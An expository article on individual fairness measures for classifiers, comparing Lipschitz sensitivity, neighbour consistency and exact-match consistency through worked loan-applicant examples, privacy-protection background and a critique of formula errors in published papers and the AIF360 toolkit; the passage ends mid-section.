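# Individual fairness measures for classifiers: Lipschitz sensitivity, neighbour consistency and exact-match consistency

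## What individual fairness measures compare

Individual fairness is the principle that a decision procedure should treat similar people similarly. In machine learning, it is used to test classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones into categories such as "lend" and "do not lend". *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the principle its best-known mathematical form. The idea is much older, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency.

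Suppose Anna and Ben apply to the same bank for the same loan. Anna is 34 and earns 41,000 a year. Ben is 36 and earns 42,000, and their applications are otherwise identical. The bank's classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank lends to everyone whose score reaches a threshold, here 0.5. The resulting yes or no is the hard label. Anna scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.52, so only Ben gets the loan.

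Anna's and Ben's scores differ by only 0.03, but their hard labels are opposite, so whether the classifier treated them similarly depends on which output is compared. Anna has good reason to care about the hard label, because it determines what she receives. However, almost any threshold will separate some people who are nearly alike, and hard labels alone cannot distinguish Anna and Ben from a pair with scores of 0.05 and 0.95. A fairness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was computed from scores or hard labels.

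### Distance and nearest neighbours

A similarity metric expresses "nearly alike" as a number. It gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, with 0 for people whom the task gives no reason to tell apart. One simple method is to put every attribute on a common scale and then combine the differences. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) scales job experience in a hiring example by dividing the difference between two candidates by the largest difference in the dataset. Suppose the ages of the bank's applicants span 50 years and their incomes span 100,000. Anna and Ben differ by 2 years and 1,000 in income, which scale to 0.04 and 0.01. The Euclidean distance between them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, or about 0.041. Without the scaling, the distance would depend almost entirely on income.

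The recipe doesn't explain why 50 years of age should weigh as much as 100,000 of income. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty, in which a young, obese person and an old, fit person look quite different on paper but may have a similar risk of stroke. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be specific to the task, public and open to dispute, and they imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They also admitted that justifying access to such a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Experimenters rarely have a regulator to supply one. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how anonymised training data affects fairness, uses Euclidean distance. This is a sensible default for a benchmark, but it is a convention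 that isn't based on a judgement about who deserves the same loan.

Given a metric, a person's nearest neighbours are the m people at the smallest distance. Comparing only neighbours requires much less computation. A test set of 10,000 people contains almost 50 million pairs, whereas comparing each person with the 100 nearest, the number that Arcolezi and colleagues chose, takes a million comparisons. Neighbours are also the people to whom the principle applies most strongly, since it places little constraint on how a classifier treats two applicants who have nothing in common. However, everyone has m nearest neighbours, so those of an applicant with a very unusual record may not resemble that applicant much.

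### Group fairness

Another family of measures ignores pairs of people and compares groups, such as men and women. The statistical parity difference is the share of one group that gets the favourable decision minus the share of the other group that gets it. If a bank lends to 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the difference is 0.15. The equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction, restricted to people whose true outcome is favourable, in this case those who would repay. Suppose that 50 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and that the bank lends to 45 of those men and 35 of those women. The rates are 0.9 and 0.7, and the equal opportunity difference is 0.2. For both measures zero means parity. (Arcolezi and colleagues label one of their measures "equalized odds difference", a name that usually also covers errors on people who would not repay, but their formula is the equal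 opportunity difference.)

Parity between groups can coexist with plainly unfair treatment of individuals, which led Dwork and colleagues to their definition. In one of their examples, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates. The firm can pass the audit while taking little care to invite the strongest of those candidates. In a malicious version, the decision-maker deliberately selects unqualified members of the minority to build a case against selecting any in future, and the group figures still look fine.

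A classifier can also treat similar people alike and still produce a large disparity between groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric based on something like credit score splits everyone into two clusters that lie far apart. Nine tenths of the minority fall into the low-credit cluster, along with an equal number of people from the majority. A lender who shows one advertisement to each cluster, with better terms for the high-credit cluster, treats similar people alike. But 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority see the better terms, a statistical parity difference of 0.8. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the metric was right to put the clusters so far apart, which cannot be determined from the classifier's predictions.

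### How privacy protection changes the training data

A classifier can use only the detail in the records it learns from, and organisations often make records less precise before sharing them because deleting names is not enough to keep people anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, reported that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) could probably be uniquely identified by five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth. Sweeney also describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and matching it against supposedly anonymous medical data on state employees. Six people on the list shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only the governor lived in his ZIP code.

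Attributes that allow this kind of matching form a quasi-identifier. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it belongs to at least k records. The usual method is generalisation, which replaces exact values with broader categories. The table below shows this for four past borrowers, with age and income as the quasi-identifier.

| Borrower | Age before | Income before | Age after | Income after | Repaid |
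|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43,000 | 30–39 | 40,000–49,999 | yes |
| 2 | 38 | 47,000 | 30–39 | 40,000–49,999 | no |
| 3 | 52 | 61,000 | 50–59 | 60,000–69,999 | yes |
| 4 | 57 | 66,000 | 50–59 | 60,000–69,999 | yes |

Generalising the attributes makes the entries less precise but keeps them true. Every borrower is unique before the change. Afterwards, the table has two equivalence classes, which are sets of records with identical generalised attributes. Each class contains two records, so the table is 2-anonymous.

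When a few people resemble nobody else, generalising the data enough to hide them removes a lot of detail from everyone's records. Suppression avoids this by deleting records that cannot be made to fit a large enough equivalence class. Samarati's *Protecting Respondents' Identities in Microdata Release* gives the example of a table of eleven patients, including a widow whose details match no one else's. One way to keep her record and still reach 2-anonymity is to cut every birth date to the year and every ZIP code to three digits, and to withhold everyone's sex and marital status. If her record is deleted, dropping the day from the birth dates is enough. Samarati therefore prefers deletion to further generalisation, up to a limit that the data holder sets. This is reasonable as data management, but it removes the unusual people, so a model trained on the remaining records has no examples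 like them.

Two refinements of k-anonymity address a disclosure it allows. Anyone who knows that a 55-year-old acquaintance is in the table above can conclude that the acquaintance repaid, because both borrowers in that class did. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, prevents this by requiring at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive attribute in each equivalence class; the second class has only one. *t-Closeness*, by Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), instead limits how far the distribution of the sensitive attribute in any class may differ from its distribution in the whole table. Three of the four borrowers repaid, compared with half of the first class and all of the second, so each class differs from the table by 0.25.

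Perturbation changes values or labels, at random or by rule. In *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression* (2002), Sweeney objects that added noise can make a person's record untrue even where it preserves the overall statistics. The oldest example of perturbation comes from survey research. In *Randomized Response*, Warner proposed that people who might dodge a sensitive question should randomise their answers. In a simple version, each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. No single answer proves what is true of that person, but researchers can still estimate the overall share. If 40% say yes, the true figure is about 30%, since three quarters of 30% plus one quarter of 70% makes 40%.

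Differential privacy guarantees this sort of deniability. A procedure is differentially private if its output would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. A parameter, ε, sets how much the output may differ, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The US standards agency NIST calls differential privacy a relatively mature technology and notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it. In the local version, people randomise their own data before handing it over, so they need not trust the collector. Randomised response is the basic case. With the probabilities above, any given answer is at most three times as likely from one true value as from the other, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

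Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. Dwork and colleagues point out that this condition generalises differential privacy, which requires similar databases to yield similar outputs. However, a classifier trained with differential privacy is not automatically fair to individuals. The training limits how much one person's record can alter the model, but the finished model can still give two similar people very different scores.

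### Three measures of similar treatment

Suppose a bank generalises or perturbs its records and retrains its classifier. Do different measures of individual fairness agree on whether the classifier now treats similar people more similarly?

A classifier's Lipschitz sensitivity is the largest ratio, across all pairs of people, of the difference between their predictions to the distance between them. Lower is better, and a single bad pair can determine the result. Neighbour consistency is based on the average gap between each person's prediction and the mean prediction of that person's nearest neighbours, and it rises towards one as the gaps shrink. Exact-match consistency is the share of person-neighbour pairs with identical predictions. Higher is better for both consistency measures, but exact-match consistency gives no credit for predictions that are merely close. If the predictions are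 scores, 0.49 and 0.52 count as a mismatch, just as 0.05 and 0.95 do.

The comparison also depends on which version of the data the testers use. Arcolezi and colleagues apply the same generalisation to their test records as to their training records. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, train one model on original data and another on data in which randomised response has altered a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, then test both on the original records. They argue that a deployed model will probably receive true data whatever it was trained on. Anna and Ben are a short distance apart in the original records, so a model may or may not score them alike, but the age and income bands in the table make them the same point, so a deterministic classifier must give them the same score.

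## Lipschitz sensitivity as a measure of fairness

Lipschitz sensitivity derives from a condition that Dwork and colleagues place on randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier M gives person x a probability for each possible decision, written M(x), and then draws one decision at random. M is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the similarity metric, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A function that obeys such a limit is called Lipschitz, meaning its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as its input changes. The closer two people are under d, the less their probabilities can differ, and two people at distance 0 must have identical probabilities.

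### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all decisions. With only two decisions, it is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Suppose the bank uses its scores as lending probabilities, so that Anna gets the loan with probability 0.49 and Ben with probability 0.52. The total variation distance is 0.03, which is less than the distance of about 0.041 that the metric gives, so this pair satisfies the condition.

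The relative ℓ∞ distance uses ratios instead. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two people's probabilities of a decision differ. Ben's chance of a loan is 1.061 times Anna's, and Anna's chance of a refusal is 1.063 times Ben's. The logarithm of the larger factor is about 0.061, which is more than 0.041, so the pair now fails.

The relative distance is never smaller than the total variation distance, and the gap is widest for rare outcomes. If one person has a 0.1% chance of a loan and another has 2%, the total variation distance is only 0.019, but the relative distance is about 3. Dwork and colleagues see a practical advantage in the relative distance having no upper limit, because a metric can then put two people at distance 5 or 50 if the task gives no reason to treat them alike. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the metric has to fit all its distances between 0 and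 1, with very different people close to 1.

Both versions severely restrict classifiers that output hard labels. Under total variation, such a classifier passes only if any two people with opposite labels are at least 1 apart. Under the relative distance, opposite hard labels are infinitely far apart, so the classifier passes only if everyone gets the same label.

### Minimising loss under the condition

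Many classifiers satisfy the condition, so the lender still has to choose one. Dwork and colleagues let the lender assign a loss to each decision for each person, then find the decision probabilities that minimise the average expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. Because the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It can still be large, since every pair of people adds a constraint.

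A program for two people shows how much the constraint can raise the expected loss. Suppose the bank expects Ben to repay and Anna to default, and counts a loss of 1 for refusing Ben or lending to Anna. Without the constraint, it would lend only to Ben, at no loss. Under total variation, Ben's chance of a loan can be at most 0.041 higher than Anna's, for instance 0.541 against 0.5. The average expected loss is then about 0.48, close to the 0.5 from tossing a coin for each of them. Even good evidence for the bank's forecast doesn't loosen this limit, because the metric is a hard constraint and the bank can minimise loss only among the classifiers that satisfy it.

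A constant classifier always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. It gives everyone the same chances, so the left side of the inequality is 0 for every pair, and distances are never negative. A bank that refuses all applicants is therefore perfectly fair by this definition. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, note that fairness is trivial to achieve on its own but difficult to combine with accuracy. Low sensitivity is hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

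The condition also holds after post-processing. Once M has drawn a decision, any further rule, even a random one, preserves the guarantee if it uses only that decision. This doesn't cover the usual practice of comparing a score with a threshold, because the threshold is applied to the probability itself, before any draw.

Dwork and colleagues also work out how much disparity between groups the condition permits. Under total variation, with no distance above 1, the largest possible statistical parity difference equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. The disparity of 0.8 in the example of the two credit clusters is the maximum if the clusters are 1 apart, since 80% of one group would have to move from one cluster to the other. If the clusters were only 0.25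 apart, no classifier that met the condition could produce a disparity above 0.2.

### The analogy with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a case of this inequality in which databases replace people and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that appear in one but not the other. A procedure is ε-differentially private exactly when it satisfies the inequality with the relative ℓ∞ distance between its output distributions. With ε = 0.5, adding one record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Adding two records doubles the distance, which raises the limit to about 2.72.

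The analogy lets Dwork and colleagues borrow the exponential mechanism from privacy research. It replaces each person x with a person y drawn at random, with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so close substitutes are the most likely. This is much quicker than solving the linear program. Dwork and colleagues state that the mechanism satisfies the condition, but in general it can exceed the condition's limit by a factor of up to two, because the probabilities for different people need different scaling to add up to 1. Halving the distances in the formula fixes this.

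The analogy with differential privacy is weakest in how the metric is obtained. Differential privacy measures the distance between two databases by counting the records in which they differ, but no comparable count exists for the distance between two loan applicants.

### From a condition to a number

Testers usually have a finished classifier and want to know how close it comes to meeting the condition. They can divide instead of comparing, and report the steepest ratio they find:

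sensitivity = the maximum, over all pairs i ≠ j, of |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / dist(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where f is the classifier's prediction. As Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, observe, every classifier has such a maximum on a finite set of distinct records, so the useful question is how large it is. If the distances come from a metric on Dwork and colleagues' scale, a value of 1 or less means that every tested pair satisfies the condition under total variation.

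Suppose two more people apply to the bank. Chloe is 50, earns 60,000 and scores 0.70. Dev is 36, earns 42,500 and scores 0.55. The table uses the same scaling as before.

| Pair | Difference in score | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.03 | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| Anna and Chloe | 0.21 | 0.372 | 0.56 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.18 | 0.333 | 0.54 |
| Anna and Dev | 0.06 | 0.043 | 1.40 |
| Ben and Dev | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6.00 |
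| Chloe and Dev | 0.15 | 0.330 | 0.45 |

The sensitivity is 6, and Ben and Dev alone determine it. Their scores differ no more than Anna's and Ben's do, but Ben and Dev are about eight times closer together than Anna and Ben. Improving the treatment of the other five pairs would leave the sensitivity at 6. It is therefore suited to guaranteeing that nobody is treated badly, but it poorly summarises how the classifier treats people in general.

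Before Dev applied, the sensitivity was 0.73. Because sensitivity is a maximum, adding people can never lower it as long as the distances stay fixed. Two classifiers are therefore comparable only on the same test set, and a larger test set will tend to produce a worse figure because it contains more close pairs.

The units matter just as much. If the bank measured age in years and income in single units of currency, Anna and Ben would be about 1,000 apart and their ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.00003. Scaling by the range in the data avoids this, but then one unusual applicant can change everyone's distances. If a very rich applicant widened the range of incomes from 100,000 to 1,000,000, the distance between Ben and Dev would shrink to 0.0005 and their ratio would rise to 60, even though their records and scores had not changed.

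Categorical features raise the same problem. Suppose a salaried and a self-employed applicant differ only in employment type, and their scores differ by 0.3. If each employment type has its own 0-or-1 column, the applicants differ by 1 in two columns, so their distance is √2 and the ratio is 0.21. If the bank instead numbers the types from 1 to 5, and these two are 1 and 5, the distance is 4 and the ratio is 0.075.

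The scale can also depend on the model under test. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, describe this problem in networks that learn several tasks at once, such as predicting both a patient's risk of death and length of stay in hospital. Auditors often derive the permitted gap between two predictions from distances in the network's own representation of the data. If a network spreads its representations further apart, the permitted gap grows and measured unfairness falls, even if the predictions are no more alike. Ding and colleagues recommend setting the permitted gaps once, from reference data, and using them for every model. On their clinical data, this sometimes ranked ordinary task-balancing methods above their own fairness method. A sensitivity ratio would have the same defect if its denominator came from the model under test.

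### How stable the maximum is

A small distance in the denominator magnifies any error in the metric. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, measured this effect on 14 synthetic and real datasets. For each dataset, they generated a random "true" metric, estimated it from simulated answers to questions of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?", and trained a neural network to be fair under the estimate. They then computed the maximum ratio under both metrics.

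On a dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, the maximum was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one, so the network fails under the estimated metric but passes under the true one. Across all the datasets, the gap between the two figures ranged from about 1% to 160%. A second measure, an average, shows how much a model's errors grow when an algorithm moves each person to a nearby point chosen to make the prediction worse. For the credit card data, the two metrics gave averages of 0.998 and 1.003, and on no dataset did they differ by more than about 6%. The average is more stable, but it can stay close to 1 even when the classifier treats the two people in a few pairs very differently, which the maximum is meant to detect.

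Pérez-Peralta and colleagues deal with the instability by reporting the 99th percentile of the ratios instead of the maximum. This ignores the steepest 1% of pairs, or about 500,000 pairs among 10,000 people. A classifier could treat as many as 50 people inconsistently with everyone else without affecting the 99th percentile.

### Identical records and hard labels

Two identical records are at distance 0, and a deterministic classifier gives them the same prediction, so their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. They satisfy the original inequality, since 0 ≤ 0, but testers who compute ratios have to decide how to handle them. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues leave such pairs out. Another option is to add a tiny constant to every distance, which gives identical records a ratio of 0 but slightly lowers every other ratio. The choice hardly matters when duplicates are rare, but it matters more after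 generalisation, which deliberately makes records identical.

If two people are at distance 0 but receive different predictions, the ratio is infinite. This is correct, because the classifier distinguishes between people who are identical under the metric. It can happen when the metric ignores an attribute that the classifier uses, such as gender. A program that skips every pair at distance 0 would miss these cases.

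With hard labels, two predictions differ by either 0 or 1, so a pair's ratio is 0 if the labels match and one divided by the pair's distance if they differ. The sensitivity is the largest of these ratios, which comes from the closest two people with different labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank refuses Anna and accepts the other three. Ben is the closest of them to Anna, so the sensitivity is 1/0.041, or about 24. Ben and Dev, who had the largest ratio for scores, now have a ratio of 0 because both get the loan.

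This figure depends on where people happen to lie near the boundary, not on how sharply the scores change there. As a test set grows, it will usually include closer pairs of people on opposite sides of the boundary, and the figure will keep rising. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) identifies a related problem when applicants can change their features in response to the classifier. Under certain conditions on the scores, a fixed threshold can never be individually fair because the outcome jumps at a single point, whereas a suitably randomised threshold can be. If the bank drew its threshold evenly from between 0.3 and 0.7, Anna's chance of a loan would be 0.475 and Ben's 0.55, and their ratio would fall from 24 to about 1.8. The drawback is that some loans would depend on luck, and Anna could still be refused a loan when Ben was given one.

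Using scores avoids the jump, but the result also depends on how testers compare them. Arcolezi and colleagues do not specify the numerator of their ratio, but they mention entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, as a common basis for it. Subtracting one entropy from another would be a mistake, because it would treat nearly opposite scores such as 0.1 and 0.9, which are equally uncertain, as identical.

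### Weaker versions of the condition

Several researchers have relaxed the condition, either because checking every pair is expensive or because a single pair has so much influence.

One way is to apply the limit only to pairs within some radius τ. Zhao and Ng (2026) explain in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that τ is hard to choose, because a small radius leaves many people with nobody to be compared with, while a large one includes people who are not meaningfully similar. At a radius of 0.1, the bank would still flag Ben and Dev as a pair, but it could not check Chloe's treatment because nobody is that close to her. Zhao and Ng therefore report, alongside their fairness scores, how many people have at least one neighbour. They also prove that a limit of c within radius τ keeps each person's prediction within cτ of the neighbours' average. A local limit loses the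 least protection where the data is dense, because a chain of small permitted steps still restricts the total change. Across an empty gap, such as the one between the two credit clusters, it permits any difference.

Arcolezi and colleagues compare each person with only 100 neighbours to save computation, so their maximum can fall well below the full sensitivity but never exceed it. In a crowded part of the data, 100 people with scores similar to Ben's may all be closer to him than the one applicant whose score is very different. Duplicates make this worse, because if 100 other records are identical to Ben's, all his neighbours may be at distance 0, and none of his ratios is defined.

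Rothblum and Yona instead let the limit fail for a small share of pairs. Their classifier is approximately fair if, for two people drawn at random, the probability that

|f(x) − f(y)| > d(x, y) + γ

is at most α, where γ is a small extra allowance. They have a good reason for giving up the perfect version. A classifier can satisfy the limit for every pair in a training set and still break it for people outside the set, and no finite sample can rule that out. The approximate version does carry over: if the sample is large enough and the class of possible classifiers isn't too complex, a classifier that is approximately fair on the sample is very probably almost as fair on the population. To prove this they put each person in the sample into only one pair, so that the pairs are independent. They also construct a task, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for which a perfectly fair and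 accurate classifier exists but no efficient learning method that insists on perfect fairness can do noticeably better than guessing.

Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that this version doesn't protect single individuals or small groups. With α = 0.01, it has the same limitation as the 99th percentile. It protects groups much larger than α, and only on average, although the measure is meant to protect individuals.

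Distributional versions average over people. In *SENSEI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) imagine an opponent who moves every person to some other point, choosing the moves that change the predictions most, subject to an average distance of at most ε. The classifier is fair if the average change in prediction is at most δ. They interpret Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit of the US labour market in this way. The audit sent employers fictitious résumés under African-American-sounding or white-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Swapping the name is one such move, and the difference in callbacks is the change it causes.

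Yurochkin and Sun prove that, under an average guarantee, the share of people whose prediction could change by τ or more within distance ε is at most δ/τ. If δ is 0.02, at most 10% of people could see a change of 0.2 or more. Their test is stricter than the original in one respect, because the opponent can move some people further than ε and compensate by leaving others in place.

However, it also fixes a single scale. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a classifier has Lipschitz constant L exactly when, for every distance ρ, moving anyone by up to ρ changes the prediction by at most Lρ. Checking only one distance is therefore not enough. With L = 1, a check only at ρ = 0.1 would allow Ben's and Dev's predictions to differ by 0.1, although they are only 0.005 apart, which gives a ratio of 20.

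### Prediction sensitivity for text classifiers

For text, it is hard to say how far apart two people are, and Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, avoid comparing pairs altogether. They ask how quickly the prediction for one text would change if its features changed slightly. Their measure is

P = wᵀJv,

where J is a table containing the absolute slope of each class probability with respect to each input feature. The weights w say how much each class counts, and the weights v say how much each feature counts. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so P is a weighted average of slopes.

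Krishna and colleagues prove that if a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, then P is at most L. The proof compares an input with a copy that differs in only one feature. The condition limits the change in prediction to L times the change in that feature. As the change in the feature shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the two changes approaches the slope, so neither the slopes in the table nor their average can exceed L.

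The bound doesn't work in reverse. Suppose a loan score has a slope of 0.2 in age and 0.6 in income. With equal weights P is 0.4, and with all the weight on age it is 0.2, but in the steepest direction the score changes at a rate of 0.63. The proof also needs the condition to hold for all possible inputs. A maximum ratio computed from a test set doesn't establish this, because the score may be much steeper at inputs between the tested records than the ratios for those records show.

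Krishna and colleagues tested whether P matches what people regard as bias, using one classifier that predicts occupations from short biographies and another that detects toxic comments. For 900 outputs from each classifier, at least three crowd workers per output judged whether the prediction looked biased by gender. With equal weight on all features, P correlated only weakly with their judgements, at 0.21 for biographies and 0.12 for comments. A simpler test, which swaps gendered words and records the change in prediction, reached correlations of 0.33 and 0.21. The best version of P took its weights from a second classifier trained to guess gender, combined with the numerical representations of the words, and reached 0.44 and 0.37.

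The improvement came from the weights. Sensitivity to gender correlated somewhat with the workers' judgements of bias, while overall sensitivity correlated much less. Even the best correlation is moderate, and the workers agreed only moderately with one another. They also saw only outputs that the classifiers had got wrong, so the experiment didn't measure bias in correct predictions. The weights became less useful when the researchers removed half of the female examples from the second classifier's training data, and the correlation for biographies fell to 0.26, below that of the word-swapping test.

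P requires a model whose slopes can be computed. This includes most neural networks but excludes decision trees, whose scores change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Krishna and colleagues also warn that P's value means little by itself, and recommend using it only to compare models with the same inputs and classes.

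## Neighbour consistency and exact-match consistency

Lipschitz sensitivity depends on the single worst pair of people. Consistency measures average over the whole dataset instead, comparing each person with the m nearest neighbours. Three versions are in circulation, and papers and software often use the same name for more than one of them. For n people, with j running over the neighbours of person i, they are:

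neighbour consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(xⱼ)|

pairwise consistency = 1 − (1/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|

exact-match consistency = (1/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ) = f(xⱼ)]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the two predictions are identical and 0 otherwise. For predictions between 0 and 1, all three measures also lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced neighbour consistency in *Learning Fair Representations*, which presents a method for recoding people's records to hide whether they belong to a protected group. They used the measure to check whether similar people still received similar predictions. On datasets about credit, income and hospital stays, their method scored higher than the three alternatives they tested. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) introduced the pairwise version in *iFair*, which describes a later method of the same kind.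 Exact-match consistency follows a formula in the anonymisation audit by Arcolezi and colleagues.

### Why the measures agree on hard labels

Suppose every prediction is 0 or 1, and a share a of person i's neighbours have the opposite prediction to person i. The neighbours' mean prediction is 1 − a if person i's prediction is 1 and a if it is 0, so the gap between person i's prediction and the mean is a in both cases. In the pairwise version, each neighbour with the opposite prediction contributes a difference of 1 and every other neighbour contributes 0, so the average difference is also a. The share of exact matches is 1 − a. All three measures therefore give person i the value 1 − a, and their overall values are equal because each measure averages over the same people.

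For example, if the bank refuses Anna but lends to four of her five nearest neighbours, her value is 0.2 on every version.

### Where they part on scores

When a classifier outputs scores, the measures can differ, but neighbour consistency is never lower than pairwise consistency, which is never lower than exact-match consistency. The first inequality holds because the difference between a person's score and their neighbours' average score cannot exceed the average difference between the person's score and each neighbour's score. The second holds because two scores between 0 and 1 differ by 0 if they match and by at most 1 if they don't, so the average difference cannot exceed the share of mismatches.

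The table shows how far apart the three values can be for one person with four neighbours.

| Person's prediction | Neighbours' predictions | Neighbour consistency | Pairwise | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1 (hard label) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

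In the top row, every neighbour's score is 0.40 away from the person's, but the gaps point in opposite directions and cancel in the mean. Neighbour consistency is therefore perfect even though the neighbours are split between near-certain refusal and near-certain acceptance. The bottom row shows the same five people after the bank applies its threshold of 0.5, which makes the disagreement visible again. Waller and colleagues raised the concern that averaging can obscure individual unfairness. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note this concern but keep the measure because it is simple. They report the average gap without subtracting it from one, so lower is better in their results. Zemel and colleagues' own method predicted scores, so cancellation could have raised its consistency.

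Exact match has the opposite weakness. It counts a difference of 0.01 as a complete mismatch in the second row, while the third row does much better despite containing a neighbour with a score of 0.10. The other two measures rank the second row above the third. Rounding the scores first helps only a little, since 0.704 and 0.706 still round to different values at two decimal places.

Exact-match consistency on scores also depends heavily on the type of classifier. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same score. Logistic regression computes a score from a weighted sum of the attributes, so almost any two different records get at least slightly different scores. A tree can therefore score higher than logistic regression on exact-match consistency without treating similar people more similarly.

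The 2023 survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* attributes to Dwork and colleagues a measure that counts how many pairs of similar people receive the same classification. This measure is close to exact-match consistency, but Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition does not require identical predictions.

### Errors in the published formulas

The formula in Zemel and colleagues has a misplaced 1/m. It divides the whole gap by m, when it should divide only the sum of the neighbours' predictions:

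1 − (1/(nm)) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ f(xⱼ)|

For a person with a positive label whose five neighbours are all positive, the formula subtracts 5 from 1, takes the absolute value, 4, and divides it by 5 to get 0.8. The result is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, when it should be 1. The next table gives the other cases for a person with a positive label and five neighbours.

| Positive neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
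| Correct value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Value from the 2013 formula | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The error does not affect people with negative labels, because subtracting the sum from 0 and dividing by five gives the same gap as using the mean. A bank that refuses everyone would therefore score 1, while a bank that accepts everyone would score 0.2, or 0.01 with 100 neighbours. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because Zemel and colleagues write that values close to one indicate similar treatment of similar inputs, which is true only of the corrected formula.

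Lahoti and colleagues mention in a footnote that they fixed "a minor bug in the formula". Their version gives the right answer for hard labels, but it also moves the absolute value inside the sum over neighbours, which turns neighbour consistency into pairwise consistency. This matters for their ranking experiments, where the predictions are scores and opposite gaps no longer cancel. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Zemel and colleagues, even though both papers call the measure yNN.

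The misprint also spread to the documentation of AIF360, a widely used open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. In version 0.2.3, the description of the consistency function contains the misprinted 2013 formula, but the code correctly takes the neighbours' mean. Anyone who wrote a new program from that description would have got the wrong calculation. The documentation for version 0.3.0 still has the misplaced factor, and the documentation for 0.4.0 has the corrected formula.

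Another package, fairdo, cites Zemel and colleagues for its consistency score but computes the pairwise version. The two versions give the same result on hard labels, but when the classifier outputs scores, a user who switches from the mean version to fairdo's could see consistency fall without any change in the classifier.

Arcolezi and colleagues interpret their measure, "neighborhood consistency fairness", in a way that conflicts with its formula. The formula averages an indicator that equals 1 when two predictions are identical, so a higher value means more agreement. Yet they state that lower values are better, and they interpret falling values in their experiments as fewer inconsistencies. If they computed the share of mismatches, their interpretation is right and the formula is wrong, but if they computed the formula as written, the results they describe as improvements are declines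 in consistency.

Mismatches seem more likely, because generalisation should produce more identical predictions. The paper does not make this clear, but it could be checked in the code that Arcolezi and colleagues have published on GitHub.

It is also unclear whether they compared scores or hard labels. They define the classifier's output as a number between 0 and 1, which suggests scores, but they describe the measure as less sensitive to small inconsistencies than their similarity-weighted measure. That description fits hard labels, which usually stay the same when a score changes slightly. If the measure compared scores, even the smallest difference would count as an inconsistency.

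### Weighting differences by similarity

Arcolezi and colleagues' similarity-weighted measure, which they call "similarity fairness", lies between pairwise consistency and Lipschitz sensitivity:

similarity-weighted difference = (1/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| · sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

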